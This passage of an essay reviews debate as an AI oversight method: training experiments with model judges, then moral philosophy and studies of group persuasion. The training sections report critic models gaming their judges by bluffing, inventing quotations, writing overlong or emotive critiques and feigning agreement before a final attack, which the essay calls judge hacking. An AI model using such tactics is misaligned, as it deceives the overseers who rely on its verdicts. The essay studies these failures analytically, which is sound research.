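The debaters may also have stopped improving well before training ended. When the researchers had earlier and later versions play each other, Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%. The rest of the run shows that the judge could withstand long training, but not that it could withstand increasingly skilled opponents.

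In a further test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she learned to solve the problems correctly. The researchers suggest that solving the problems was an easier way to win than defending wrong answers. The same thing happened without a critic, so the judge alone was enough to reward honesty at first. The reward also overrode Bob's usual instruction to confirm correct solutions, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

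### How critics exploit the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. He can't have been right that often, so the added skill mostly helped the dishonest side. The researchers think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice remained accurate. However, a word limit may not leave a critic who has found a subtle error enough room to explain it.

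The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal had made no difference under the normal judge, but it kept the weakened judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what she achieved under the normal judge without a rebuttal.

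A rebuttal is most useful when the critic lies and the judge can't detect the lie alone. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critics had no incentive to lie, and in the pairings where debate helped, the judges were already checking what they read. This helps explain why rebuttals added nothing.

The mathematics experiment also directly tested whether Bob could get the judge to recognise the truth. The researchers held Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change. Similarly, an honest debater in the 2024 logic puzzles could identify the flaw and still lose.

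Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a worse result from a similar experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer version of the game, the proposer offers a solution, the critic attacks it, the proposer replies, and the critic gives the final response.

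The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, which was the same Qwen model used for the debaters, also became less accurate, but more slowly.

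Yet the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. With the weaker judge, they ended up more accurate than after training without a critic, but less accurate than after training on the true answers. This is possible because the proposer learns from differences in reward. If a judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, a correct solution still gets five times as much reward on average. Debate training can therefore produce better answers while the truth's advantage in the debates shrinks. Wells and colleagues urge caution about the improvement because they ran each condition only once and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison.

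### Why the two training experiments differ

Giving the critic the last word can't explain the difference by itself, since Bob also spoke last in the main version of the DeepMind experiment. But his critiques could be at most 150 words, while the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or somewhat under 600 words, in each turn. The judges also differed: Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and the DeepMind judge also became easy to bluff when the researchers weakened it.

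The difficulty of the problems probably also matters. The DeepMind researchers point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic who reports only real errors can win at most 5% of the time, and can win more often only by persuading the judge to reject correct work. In the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak, so Bob could get much more reward by finding real mistakes. The same problem would arise there if Alice became good enough, because honest criticism earns less reward as she improves.

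These explanations are all plausible, but neither team changed one factor at a time to match the other's experiment, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributes.

### Choosing the strongest critique

*Debate with self play best of N optimization* (Gould and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested a substitute for training that lets researchers strengthen each side separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, along with 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The researchers imitated a more skilled proposer by favouring the solutions that did best with the judge, and a more skilled critic by favouring the critiques that did most to make the judge reject a solution.

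On the programming problems, favouring the solutions that the judge liked best made the chosen solutions less accurate, much as training without a critic did in the DeepMind experiment. Adding an ordinary critic generally made them more accurate, but a stronger critic brought no significant further gain. A round of rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

The average combines problems with different results. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, where they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critics could not find such an input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the results worse. Skill at refutation helped the true side when the critic could find the flaw, but otherwise selecting for persuasiveness could only make the critique sound more convincing.

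One of the successes is less reassuring on a closer look. The program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point in a network. The proposer had guessed its formula from a single example. The formula gives six steps for a network with a centre and two outer points. A weak critic also worked out six, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic said the true answer is four, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

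The correct answer is five, because the walker takes one step out, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other outer point. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its counterexample contained a mistake that the judge evidently missed. A false counterexample to a correct program might have impressed the judge just as much.

A follow-up comment on the post suggests that much of the benefit came from having many critiques rather than one strong one. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals. If this holds more widely, several independent critics of ordinary skill may be more useful than one who is very good at winning.

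The DeepMind researchers disagreed, concluding that both sides must be trained together. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic. The results may differ because Gould and colleagues chose from a fixed set of solutions, whereas Alice could keep learning until she found ways around an unchanging critic. The DeepMind samples were also too small to detect modest benefits. In addition, the critics could not reason privately before writing, so they sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted them.

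### Conditions under which skill favours truth

Added skill favoured the true side most clearly when debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. Without verified quotations, the benefit depended on a critic who could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and on a judge who checked the critic's claims. A very weak judge may not be able to check them. In the 2024 experiment, on the tasks without articles, the weakest judge did worse after debates than alone, and Carro and colleagues' small model judges also tended to lose accuracy.

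When training rewards debaters for winning, the rules of the debate also affect which side benefits. Keeping critiques short made it harder for Bob to win through length, and a right of reply helped Alice when the judge was easy to bluff. There must also be enough real errors for the critic to find. If the critic can win more often by sounding convincing than by being right, training will make it more convincing, and the honest side will lose more debates as its opponent improves.

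The evidence supports the claim that skill helps the true side as long as finding and showing real flaws is the best way to win, but not the broader claim that truth's advantage grows with skill. Researchers can create these conditions for some problems in mathematics and programming, where they can use an answer key to notice when a judge begins to fail and then change the rules. The DeepMind researchers found their word limits this way. The safety case for debate needs judges who are right often enough in research settings where developers would have no answer key for most questions.

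The gaps in ability between debaters and judges were also modest. The DeepMind judge could solve two thirds of the problems by itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 was judging its immediate successor. None of these experiments tested debaters whose reasoning was so advanced that the judge couldn't check even a single disputed step.

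## What the honest side is when the question is moral

Experimenters could tell when the honest debater had won because they knew which digit was in the image or who had taken the necklace. There is no such known answer to whether people in rich countries ought to give away much of their income. This puts the fourth premise in doubt because, although a judge can decide the last step of a moral dispute, it is unclear what would make the decision correct. Philosophers disagree about this, and the claim that truth has an advantage means something different on each account.

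### What would make a moral answer correct

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, and one debater says that people ought to give to starving people far away while the other denies it. One of the two is then the honest debater, even if nobody can tell which, and truth has an advantage or disadvantage that nobody can measure. Realists still have a problem with the judge, who can consult only his own sense of right and wrong once the dispute comes down to whether distance matters. If that sense errs in a predictable way, a liar can exploit the error, and researchers, who have no answer key for moral questions, would not notice.

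Other philosophers define the right answer by what a judge in ideal conditions would think. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. His observer knows and can vividly picture every non-moral fact, and Firth admitted that describing such an observer would partly describe God. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that it is unclear how people could find out what this being would feel, or why its reactions should bind them. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined bystander who knows the relevant facts and has no connection with the people involved. People learn to imagine this bystander by judging others and noticing how others judge them.

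A realist can also listen to informed and impartial judges, but only because their reactions are evidence of what is right. On Firth's view, the reactions of ideal observers make an act right, so those observers can't all be mistaken.

John Rawls started from more ordinary people in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His competent judges need only normal intelligence and general knowledge, but they must be open to reasons, aware of their own prejudices, and able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A judgement counts only if the judge has looked into the facts, has given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak, feels certain, and has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict. Other competent judges must also have decided similar cases the same way.

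Rawls then looked for principles that would produce the same verdicts. A principle gains further support if competent judges accept it after open discussion and if it settles cases that used to divide them. It also gains support if judges come to feel that a verdict that conflicts with it was mistaken. Rawls later used the term "reflective equilibrium" for a settled fit between principles and judgements. He set aside the question of how to make his method persuasive, so he was not describing a way to win arguments.

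Expressivists think that moral sentences express attitudes rather than describe facts. Someone who says that meanness is wrong is expressing disapproval of it. Many expressivists still call moral claims true, but in doing so they are endorsing those claims. So an observer will count as honest whichever debater they agree with. If judges side with Alice over Bob in 70% of debates, an observer who shares Alice's view will report an honest win rate of 70% and one who shares Bob's will report 30%, though neither has misread the results.

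According to relativists, the same act can be right by one society's standards and wrong by another's. Smith thought something similar about manners, remarking that politeness Russians admired would seem rude at the French court. Relativism at least makes an answer key possible, because researchers can ask people what their standards are. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of a game in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right answer may be at least half. Researchers could discover this by asking people how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. However, an answer key based on a society's own standards would mark an abolitionist in a slave-owning society as the dishonest debater.

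### When winning counts as being right

Someone who believes that good arguments lead to correct moral answers may also define the correct answer as the one that survives the best argument. If the debate is the best argument available, whichever answer wins is correct by definition, and no result could count against the claim that truth has an advantage.

A milder form of this mistake could easily get into an experiment. Suppose researchers hold ten debates on the same moral question before ten different judges, and treat the answer that most judges chose as correct. The honest side's win rate can then never fall below 50%. If every judge decides by tossing a coin, the win rate will average about 62%, which looks like a clear advantage for truth.

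Firth and Rawls avoid this circle by describing good judges without mentioning their verdicts. As Ben-Moshe puts it, nobody may define the ideal conditions as the ones in which people get the right results. Rawls does not define a competent judge by the principles the judge accepts. He also excludes verdicts that a judge reached by deliberately applying a principle, because they could not be a fair test of that principle.

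People who design debates could follow the same rule by specifying equally able debaters, a well-informed judge with nothing at stake, and unlimited time, but not who should win. The truth advantage would then be the extent to which real debates favour the answer that would win in those conditions. The claim that this advantage exists could turn out to be false, so it is not circular. Nobody can hold the ideal debate, and the obvious substitute is a longer debate before better judges, which means checking some debates against others. If all the judges are well off and dislike conclusions that would cost them money, the short and long debates will agree because of that shared bias, and the agreement will look like evidence of accuracy.

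Ideal conditions might also not produce a single winner. Suppose two judges start with the same beliefs. One first hears about a stranger whom a small donation would have saved. She concludes that people have a strong duty to help, and revises her views about property to fit. The other first hears about a couple who saved for twenty years to buy a house. He concludes that people may put their own projects first, and treats rescues as a special case. Both end up informed, consistent and certain. If both positions survive all further argument, there is no single truth for debate to favour, and the win rate will depend on something else, such as which story the judges hear first.

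Rawls dealt with this possibility by excluding unstable judgements. If a third of competent judges decide a kind of case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, he counts none of their verdicts. Ben-Moshe takes an intermediate view from the philosopher Thomas Carson, that all ideal observers would agree about some moral questions but not others. Ben-Moshe thinks that slavery and genocide would be wrong from any impartial standpoint, while some virtues vary between societies. Truth could then have an advantage on questions where ideal observers would agree, even if the other questions have no single true answer.

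Joe Carlsmith's best guess about ethics had been a related view, that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of that person would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he names circularity and indeterminacy among its problems. He concludes that the view is ill-suited to providing the authoritative standard some people want from it, especially without strong empirical assumptions. It would help to assume that people who reflect by different routes end up agreeing, but nobody has established this.

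Another complaint is that the idealisation is arbitrary. If the judge's verdict is what makes an answer right, critics can ask why anyone should want a better-informed judge. A surveyor checks his spirit level because whether a floor slopes doesn't depend on what the instrument shows. If the reading determined whether the floor sloped, he would have no reason to check the instrument.

### The hope that debate reaches considered values

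Irving and Askell wanted AI systems to do what people want, and left aside what might be good in some objective sense because nobody can yet use that as a target for training. Asking people directly is not enough, because they have biases, they lack knowledge, and some questions take more thought than anyone has time for. Irving and Askell therefore suggested defining alignment by the answer a person would give if they knew everything relevant, avoided every bias someone pointed out, and could think for as long as necessary. They used Rawls's term, reflective equilibrium, for the result.

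Debate was meant to approximate this by having people choose between A and B in light of the best arguments, rather than simply state a preference. A debater can supply a missing fact, or warn a judge who is about to favour his own group. Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who will correct a bias once someone reveals it may reach fairer verdicts than he could alone, but one who welcomes statements that reinforce his bias may reach worse ones. They guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and that this threshold may vary widely between questions.

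Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions that have known answers, so that researchers can check the judges' verdicts, and working up to value-laden ones. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", people who are unusually good at judging debates, by analogy with the amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

This plan assumes that people who are good at judging factual debates will also be good at judging moral ones. Irving and Askell listed this as an open question, and noted that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another. Someone who is good at spotting a misleading quotation may be no better than anyone else at deciding whether distance matters morally. Researchers could compare a judge's moral verdicts with those of other judges, or of people given more time, but this again measures only agreement.

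Irving and Askell doubted whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They quoted the economist Robert Sugden's remark that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If there is no such agent, removing someone's errors will not uncover the person's true values. They argued that a conversation meant to convince a judge still makes sense when the judge relies on emotion and rules of thumb. That is true, but it doesn't show that the procedure gives correct results. An argument that moves a judge by emotion may bring him closer to his considered values or further from them, and his conviction looks the same either way.

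### Singer's argument in steps

A real argument shows more exactly where the premises hold and where they fail. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, discussed the nine million refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care. He argued that people in rich countries ought to give money to such causes and act wrongly if they spend it on luxuries instead. In his best-known illustration, a passer-by ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, because muddy clothes matter very little next to a death.

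A *Study Guide* to the article divides the argument into four premises, which it calls badness, preventability, insignificant sacrifice and the rescue principle.

| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad | Evaluative |
| People in rich countries can prevent some of this by giving money | Factual |
| Much of what they would otherwise buy has no moral significance | Mostly evaluative |
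| If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do it | Evaluative |

Singer preferred a stronger principle, under which people may stop helping only when they would have to sacrifice something of comparable importance. That could mean giving until another gift would hurt the giver as much as it helped anyone else. He used the weaker principle in the argument because it is harder to deny.

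Suppose Alice defends Singer's conclusion and Bob denies it, and we don't assume which of them is honest. The conclusion follows from Singer's four premises, so if it is false, at least one of them must be false. If it is true, any valid argument Bob gives against it must contain a false premise. The assumption that a false answer depends on a flaw therefore holds for both sides, at least if moral claims can be true or false. But a flaw in Alice's argument would not prove Bob right, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

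Some flaws in moral arguments are easy to find and show. Singer discusses the argument that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody is obliged to give more than £5. He points out that the conclusion leaves out the "if". It follows only that nobody would have to give more if everyone else gave £5, and not everyone else will. A judge with no views about charity can follow this reply.

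The judge can also check many of the factual claims. Singer reported that keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, or about £52 each, and that donors had given £65 million, or 14% of the total. Bob might say that private gifts let governments avoid their responsibility. Singer answered that nobody had supported this with evidence, and that if people don't give, governments seem more likely to conclude that their citizens don't care. Bob might also say that relief only postpones famine while the population keeps growing. Singer accepted the evidence about population, but concluded that people should then pay for population control. In a later postscript, he saw a serious case for refusing aid to countries that did nothing to slow their population growth. His moral principle had not changed, but his view of the facts now led to very different advice.

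The debaters can also easily find objections to the evaluative premises, without searching through thousands of steps. Bob can describe a man who comes across a new drowning child every hour of his life. If the man must save all of them, he will never do anything else. Alice can describe a child on another continent whom someone could save by pressing a button, and ask why the distance should matter.

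The judge has trouble recognising a flaw. He can see that the rescue principle makes heavy demands, but a demanding principle isn't necessarily false. Singer accepted that people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering if conditions are bad enough, and took this as a criticism of ordinary standards. The judge may also have a personal interest in the answer, since a verdict for Alice will cost him money if he is well off and may help him get food if he is a refugee. Rawls would exclude either verdict if the judge stood to gain from it directly.

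The dispute also has no obvious last step that the judge can settle correctly. The philosopher John Arthur argued that people may give more weight to their own interests simply because the interests are theirs. Singer replied that this conflicts with the impartiality built into the idea of a moral judgement, but he conceded that someone could think fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. Alice and Bob can repeat this exchange, but they can't simplify it.

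Irving and Askell note that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw, because the judge has nothing to check. A judge of Singer's argument can consult his own reaction to the cases, but the debaters are arguing partly about whether that reaction is correct. Rawls would not even count a reaction to Singer's hypothetical pond, because he excluded judgements about hypothetical cases and wanted ones that people had made about real conflicts.

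### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

Bob can also reject the argument without identifying which step is wrong. He can say that he is more certain that people may keep most of their income than that all of Alice's premises are true, so at least one premise must be false. Singer expected some readers to feel that "there must be something wrong with the argument somewhere" because its conclusion is so far from what everyone has always thought. He answered by quoting Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the rich owe whatever they have in superabundance to the poor. The quotation shows that not everyone has always thought as Bob does, but this gives Bob a reason to be less certain only if he was relying on everyone's agreement.

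Bob's reply is logically sound. A valid argument shows that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, but it doesn't show whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Someone who is 95% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. If the premises aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The conclusion must be at least as likely as it is that all the premises are true, and it may be more likely, since it could be true even if a premise is false.

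Now suppose Bob is 90% sure that the conclusion is false. He can then give the ten premises at most a 10% chance of all being true. If they are independent, he can do this by lowering his confidence in each from 95% to 79%, without calling any of them false.

Spreading small doubts across the premises is harder when the argument is shorter. To give Singer's four premises a joint chance of 10%, Bob would have to lower his confidence in each to about 56%. He can hardly be that unsure whether death from starvation is bad, and evidence may make him almost certain that aid saves lives. His doubt must then fall mostly on the other two premises, and the judge can ask him what is wrong with them.

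People are sometimes clearly right to reject an argument because of its conclusion. Barnes was right to reject her own argument about water pipes, because it implied that someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists have strong evidence against such machines that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning about pipes. Bob needs comparable support for his certainty about ordinary morality, and Singer gives a reason to distrust that certainty. Following the philosopher J. O. Urmson, he suggests that societies teach the duties they need to survive, such as not stealing, and can manage without duties to foreigners. Bob's certainty may therefore reflect what was useful to his society. But Bob can reply that perhaps people feel strongly about the child in the pond because their communities depended on such rescues, in which case the feeling may be a poor guide to duties towards strangers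 far away.

Alice can make the same kind of reply to Bob. Many people believe that they must save the child, that they may ignore the appeal for refugees, and that there is no morally important difference between the two cases. These beliefs can't all be true. Alice can say that she is surer of the duty to save than of anything in Bob's defence, so his defence must contain a mistake, even if she can't find it.

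The same stand-off occurs over an obfuscated argument, where a debater is sure that a flaw exists but can't locate it, but the causes are different. An obfuscated argument is too long for the judge to check, whereas Singer's is short enough for the judge to consider every step within minutes. Someone could also settle the physics question by building the pipes and measuring how far the water squirts, but no calculation or experiment would show whether the rescue principle is false. Under the rules of prover-estimator debate, Bob could spread his doubt over the four premises without penalty, but the judge would still have to settle one of them in the end.

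### The case that truth keeps an edge

Besides intuition, many moral positions depend on factual claims and on exceptions that their defenders make for themselves. A debater can attack these claims and exceptions without first changing the judge's values.

Ben-Moshe describes John Newton, an eighteenth-century slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. People often told Newton that Africans deserved little compassion because African parents commonly sold their children, and children their parents. Newton, who had lived among Africans, answered that he had never heard of a single instance. Rawls gives the example of the Inquisition, which defended its work by claiming that heretics increased the number of the damned. He replied that no ordinary evidence supported this claim, and that beliefs need such evidence when people act on them in ways that harm others. A debater could make either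 reply to a judge who had not yet decided whether slavery or persecution is wrong.

An honest debater can also expose special pleading. Ben-Moshe points out that even slaveholders generally expect impartial treatment in disputes among themselves. They already accept part of the principle that condemns them, and have to explain why it doesn't extend to slaves. If they answer that slaves lack certain feelings, they are making a testable factual claim.

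Researchers could measure this kind of advantage without a full answer key. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such an experiment, since an argument against a candidate's name might strike some judges as obviously racist. Most people agree that the name should make no difference, so researchers can count how often the verdict changes when only the name does, without knowing who deserves the job.

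This advantage doesn't depend on which account of moral correctness is right. A realist and a follower of Firth both want judges to have the facts. A relativist can show that a society is breaking its own standards, and an expressivist can show that someone's attitudes rest on a mistake or conflict with one another. If a position needs false claims and unexplained exceptions, its defender has more to defend than the opponent does.

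### The case that it does not

Consistency rules out some combinations of beliefs, but it gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining combinations over another. A man who would save the child but not the refugee can become consistent either by sending money or by deciding that he needn't save the child. Few people would accept the second option, but a debater who defended it openly would have no contradiction to hide, and the judge could reject it only because of how strongly he feels about the child.

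Debaters may also disagree about what counts as special pleading. Favouring one's own interests is special pleading if morality requires strict impartiality, and proper if it doesn't. Ben-Moshe openly builds his account on a commitment to impartiality that he thinks people already have. This works against a slaveholder who wants fairness among slaveholders, but less well against Arthur, who can accept that everyone is equally permitted to put themselves first.

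Correcting factual errors helps whichever side has the facts right, which may not be the side with the right moral view. If a charity wasted every pound it received, someone arguing against donating to it could win the debate without addressing the rescue principle. A debater with a weak moral case can also keep the argument on facts that favour him.

Demanding and undemanding moral views both have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Skilled debaters will find these consequences on both sides, and the judge will have to decide which trouble him more. His answer may depend on his upbringing or his income. More skill would not help the true side here, because neither debater has missed anything.

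The case that truth has no advantage is stronger for disputes like Singer's, in which both sides can get their facts right and avoid contradicting themselves. Argument can still eliminate many bad moral positions by exposing factual errors or contradictions, as it did with some defences of the slave trade. But there is no good reason to expect it to favour the truth among the positions that remain, unless judges' intuitions happen to be reliable.

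Irving and Askell expected some disagreements to last even under ideal reflection. They suggested that an AI system facing one could choose an action that is reasonable on every view, return the question to people, or do nothing. They thought inaction would usually be safe, because it leaves things as they would be without powerful AI. In Singer's case, however, inaction is not neutral. A judge who can't decide between Alice and Bob and keeps his money has done what Bob says he may do, and the refugees get no help from him. But giving is reasonable on both views, because Bob claims only that it is optional. No action is reasonable on both views when one side calls an act a duty and the other calls it wrong.

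## Evidence from arguments over value-laden questions

No experiment can directly measure a truth advantage on a disputed moral question, because there is no answer key. Hard legal questions also lack one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two advocates argue legal questions before a model judge. On easy questions, researchers can check whether the arguments bring the judge to the right answer more often. On hard questions, the paper instead measures how easily arguments sway the judge and what makes them effective.

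The evidence on moral questions is indirect. Psychologists have studied when a right answer spreads through a group, and their findings suggest which conditions a moral question would have to meet for its right answer to spread the same way. Other researchers have recorded how moral verdicts change when people or models argue, but without knowing which verdicts were right.

### When one correct person convinces a group

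In 1986, the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out what a group needs if a single member with the right answer is to convince the rest. They called this demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right by standards they already accept. It has four conditions:

- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
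- The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin called problems with demonstrable answers intellective. Judgmental tasks, such as picking the winner of a beauty contest, are at the other end of his scale. Nobody can demonstrate an answer to these, and groups usually adopt the view that most of their members already hold.

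One correct member is often enough to convince a group on an intellective problem. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether this happens simply because people follow whoever sounds most confident. They gave 42 students short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident its author had been. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer adopted it in 18 of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer kept their own answer in all 35 cases.

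A larger experiment used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The argument converted 65 of the 166 people who had given that answer, and those who had been very sure of it were as likely to change as the rest. None of the 19 who had been right changed. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument led to a wrong answer, it persuaded only one person in 26, so people were evidently responding to the logic rather than the wording.

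Trouche and colleagues also had groups of students discuss the puzzle face to face. All 11 groups in the analysis that included someone with the right answer adopted it, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers excluded one other group, which rejected the right answer even though a member had found it. The group argued that some people, such as widowers, are neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried. The right answer depends on everyone being one or the other, so the member who had found it could no longer win the argument once the group rejected that assumption.

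Truth also had less of an advantage on some problems that have agreed answers. In 13 groups of ten-year-olds, one member found the right answer to a puzzle about buying and selling stamps, but only eight of the groups adopted it. Confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed, and Trouche and colleagues suggest that the other children may have found it hard to contradict them. In earlier research on problems about base rates, arguments for the right answer were no more convincing than arguments for the wrong one. Experts had struggled to agree about those problems too, so unsurprisingly laypeople couldn't tell which argument was better.

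Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but hardly or not at all when they could only see each other's answers. *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that discussion helps when group members disagree but have common incentives. Unlike a member of such a group, a dishonest debater does not gain by admitting a mistake, so these experiments are better evidence about judges than about debaters.

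In a thesis chapter written with Sofia Bonicalzi, Keshmirian places moral questions between Laughlin's two extremes. People who think it wrong to exploit animals usually offer evidence that animals suffer, which others can check, whereas nobody tries to prove that apples taste better than pineapples. But people have no agreed system for deciding what follows from such evidence, since even ethicists disagree about which moral theory is correct. If Laughlin and Ellis were right, the correct answer should tend to prevail on the factual parts of a moral dispute, and the majority's view on the rest.

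### Groups that discuss moral dilemmas

In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) tested how discussion changes moral judgments. In each scenario, somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people, and participants say whether this was acceptable. The researchers call a "yes" utilitarian, after the theory that acts should be judged by the total good they do. In one scenario, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but ignores it because publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that will create 10,000 jobs.

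In the first experiment, which Keshmirian's thesis describes in detail, 73 people judged each scenario alone. They then discussed half of the scenarios in groups of four or five and gave a joint verdict on each, and finally judged all the scenarios alone again. The groups found rule-breaking more acceptable than their members did on average when judging alone, both before and after the discussion. The members' private verdicts did not shift, so some had apparently agreed to a joint verdict they didn't share. In a second experiment, held online, people were less anxious during and after the discussion. The researchers think groups accept rule-breaking more readily because company makes it less stressful.

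None of this shows whether the groups judged better than their members. Discussion moved the verdicts towards the truth if the journalist acted acceptably, and otherwise moved them away from it. Psychologists can say that groups improve on the bat-and-ball problem only because that problem has a known correct answer. Knowing that stress was involved doesn't settle the matter either, because anxiety may stop people from giving 10,000 jobs their proper weight, or it may help them notice that they are about to excuse a cover-up.

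It is also uncertain whether groups become more utilitarian. Germar reports two studies of ten dilemmas in *Compromising on Moral Issues* that found evidence against such a shift. The groups rated both options as more acceptable, and as less of a duty, than their members had. They moved towards their majority's opinion, and the joint verdicts changed what members later said in private, contrary to the 2022 result. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* finds that groups give more weight to consequences than individuals do, but no less weight to moral rules. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* that six language models accepted moral violations more readily in group discussion than alone, though apparently for different reasons from people.

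Germar found movement towards the majority, as Laughlin's scale predicts for questions without demonstrable answers. Following the majority magnifies whichever way people already lean, so it helps truth only if they are more likely to be right than wrong, and nobody knows whether they are on a moral question.

### Models that argue for what they believe

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked at whether a debater was sincere, meaning that it defended what it believed, rather than whether it had the correct answer. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model kept its answer when they reworded the question. They treated each model's answer as its belief, but acknowledge that this is a weak test.

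Before a debate, the researchers gave a model a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it, then let it choose a side. The models often dropped their own view and chose the described judge's, which they rarely did without a description. The descriptions didn't match the actual judge, which was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no assigned personality and instructions to be objective. The opponent then had to argue the opposite side. If both debaters had been free to choose, both might have defended the opinion they attributed to the judge, leaving nobody to argue against it.

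When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models. Carro and colleagues attribute this to bias in the judge. But the second speaker may instead have had better opportunities to argue, since it reads its opponent's latest argument before replying and nobody can answer its last speech. Either way, the outcome depended partly on something other than the merits of the positions.

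In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view than when they opposed it. The same was true when they advised the judge without an opponent. Carro and colleagues conclude that the results support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, if lying means defending something one doesn't believe.

A simpler explanation is that the judge often voted for opinions it already held, and the debaters shared most of them. The debaters would then win more often when sincere even if sincerity made no difference. For example, if the judge ignores the arguments and always votes for its own opinion, a debater that shares its opinion on 80% of the questions will win 80% of the time when arguing for its own view and 20% when arguing against it. When the researchers repeated a debate with different models defending each side,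 the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time. They suspect that it was often voting for an opinion it already held, but they did not measure its opinions beforehand. The debaters may well have shared many of those opinions, since some of the questions had fairly obvious answers.

The ratings of individual arguments make the result even harder to interpret. The researchers had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without telling it which were which. GPT-5 tended to prefer the insincere arguments and rated them clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues point out that people find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but they doubt that this applies to models. Perhaps a debater on the less popular side has to work harder. The side with the better-rated arguments tended to lose, so a high quality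 rating is a poor guide to who will win and may be no better a guide to who is right.

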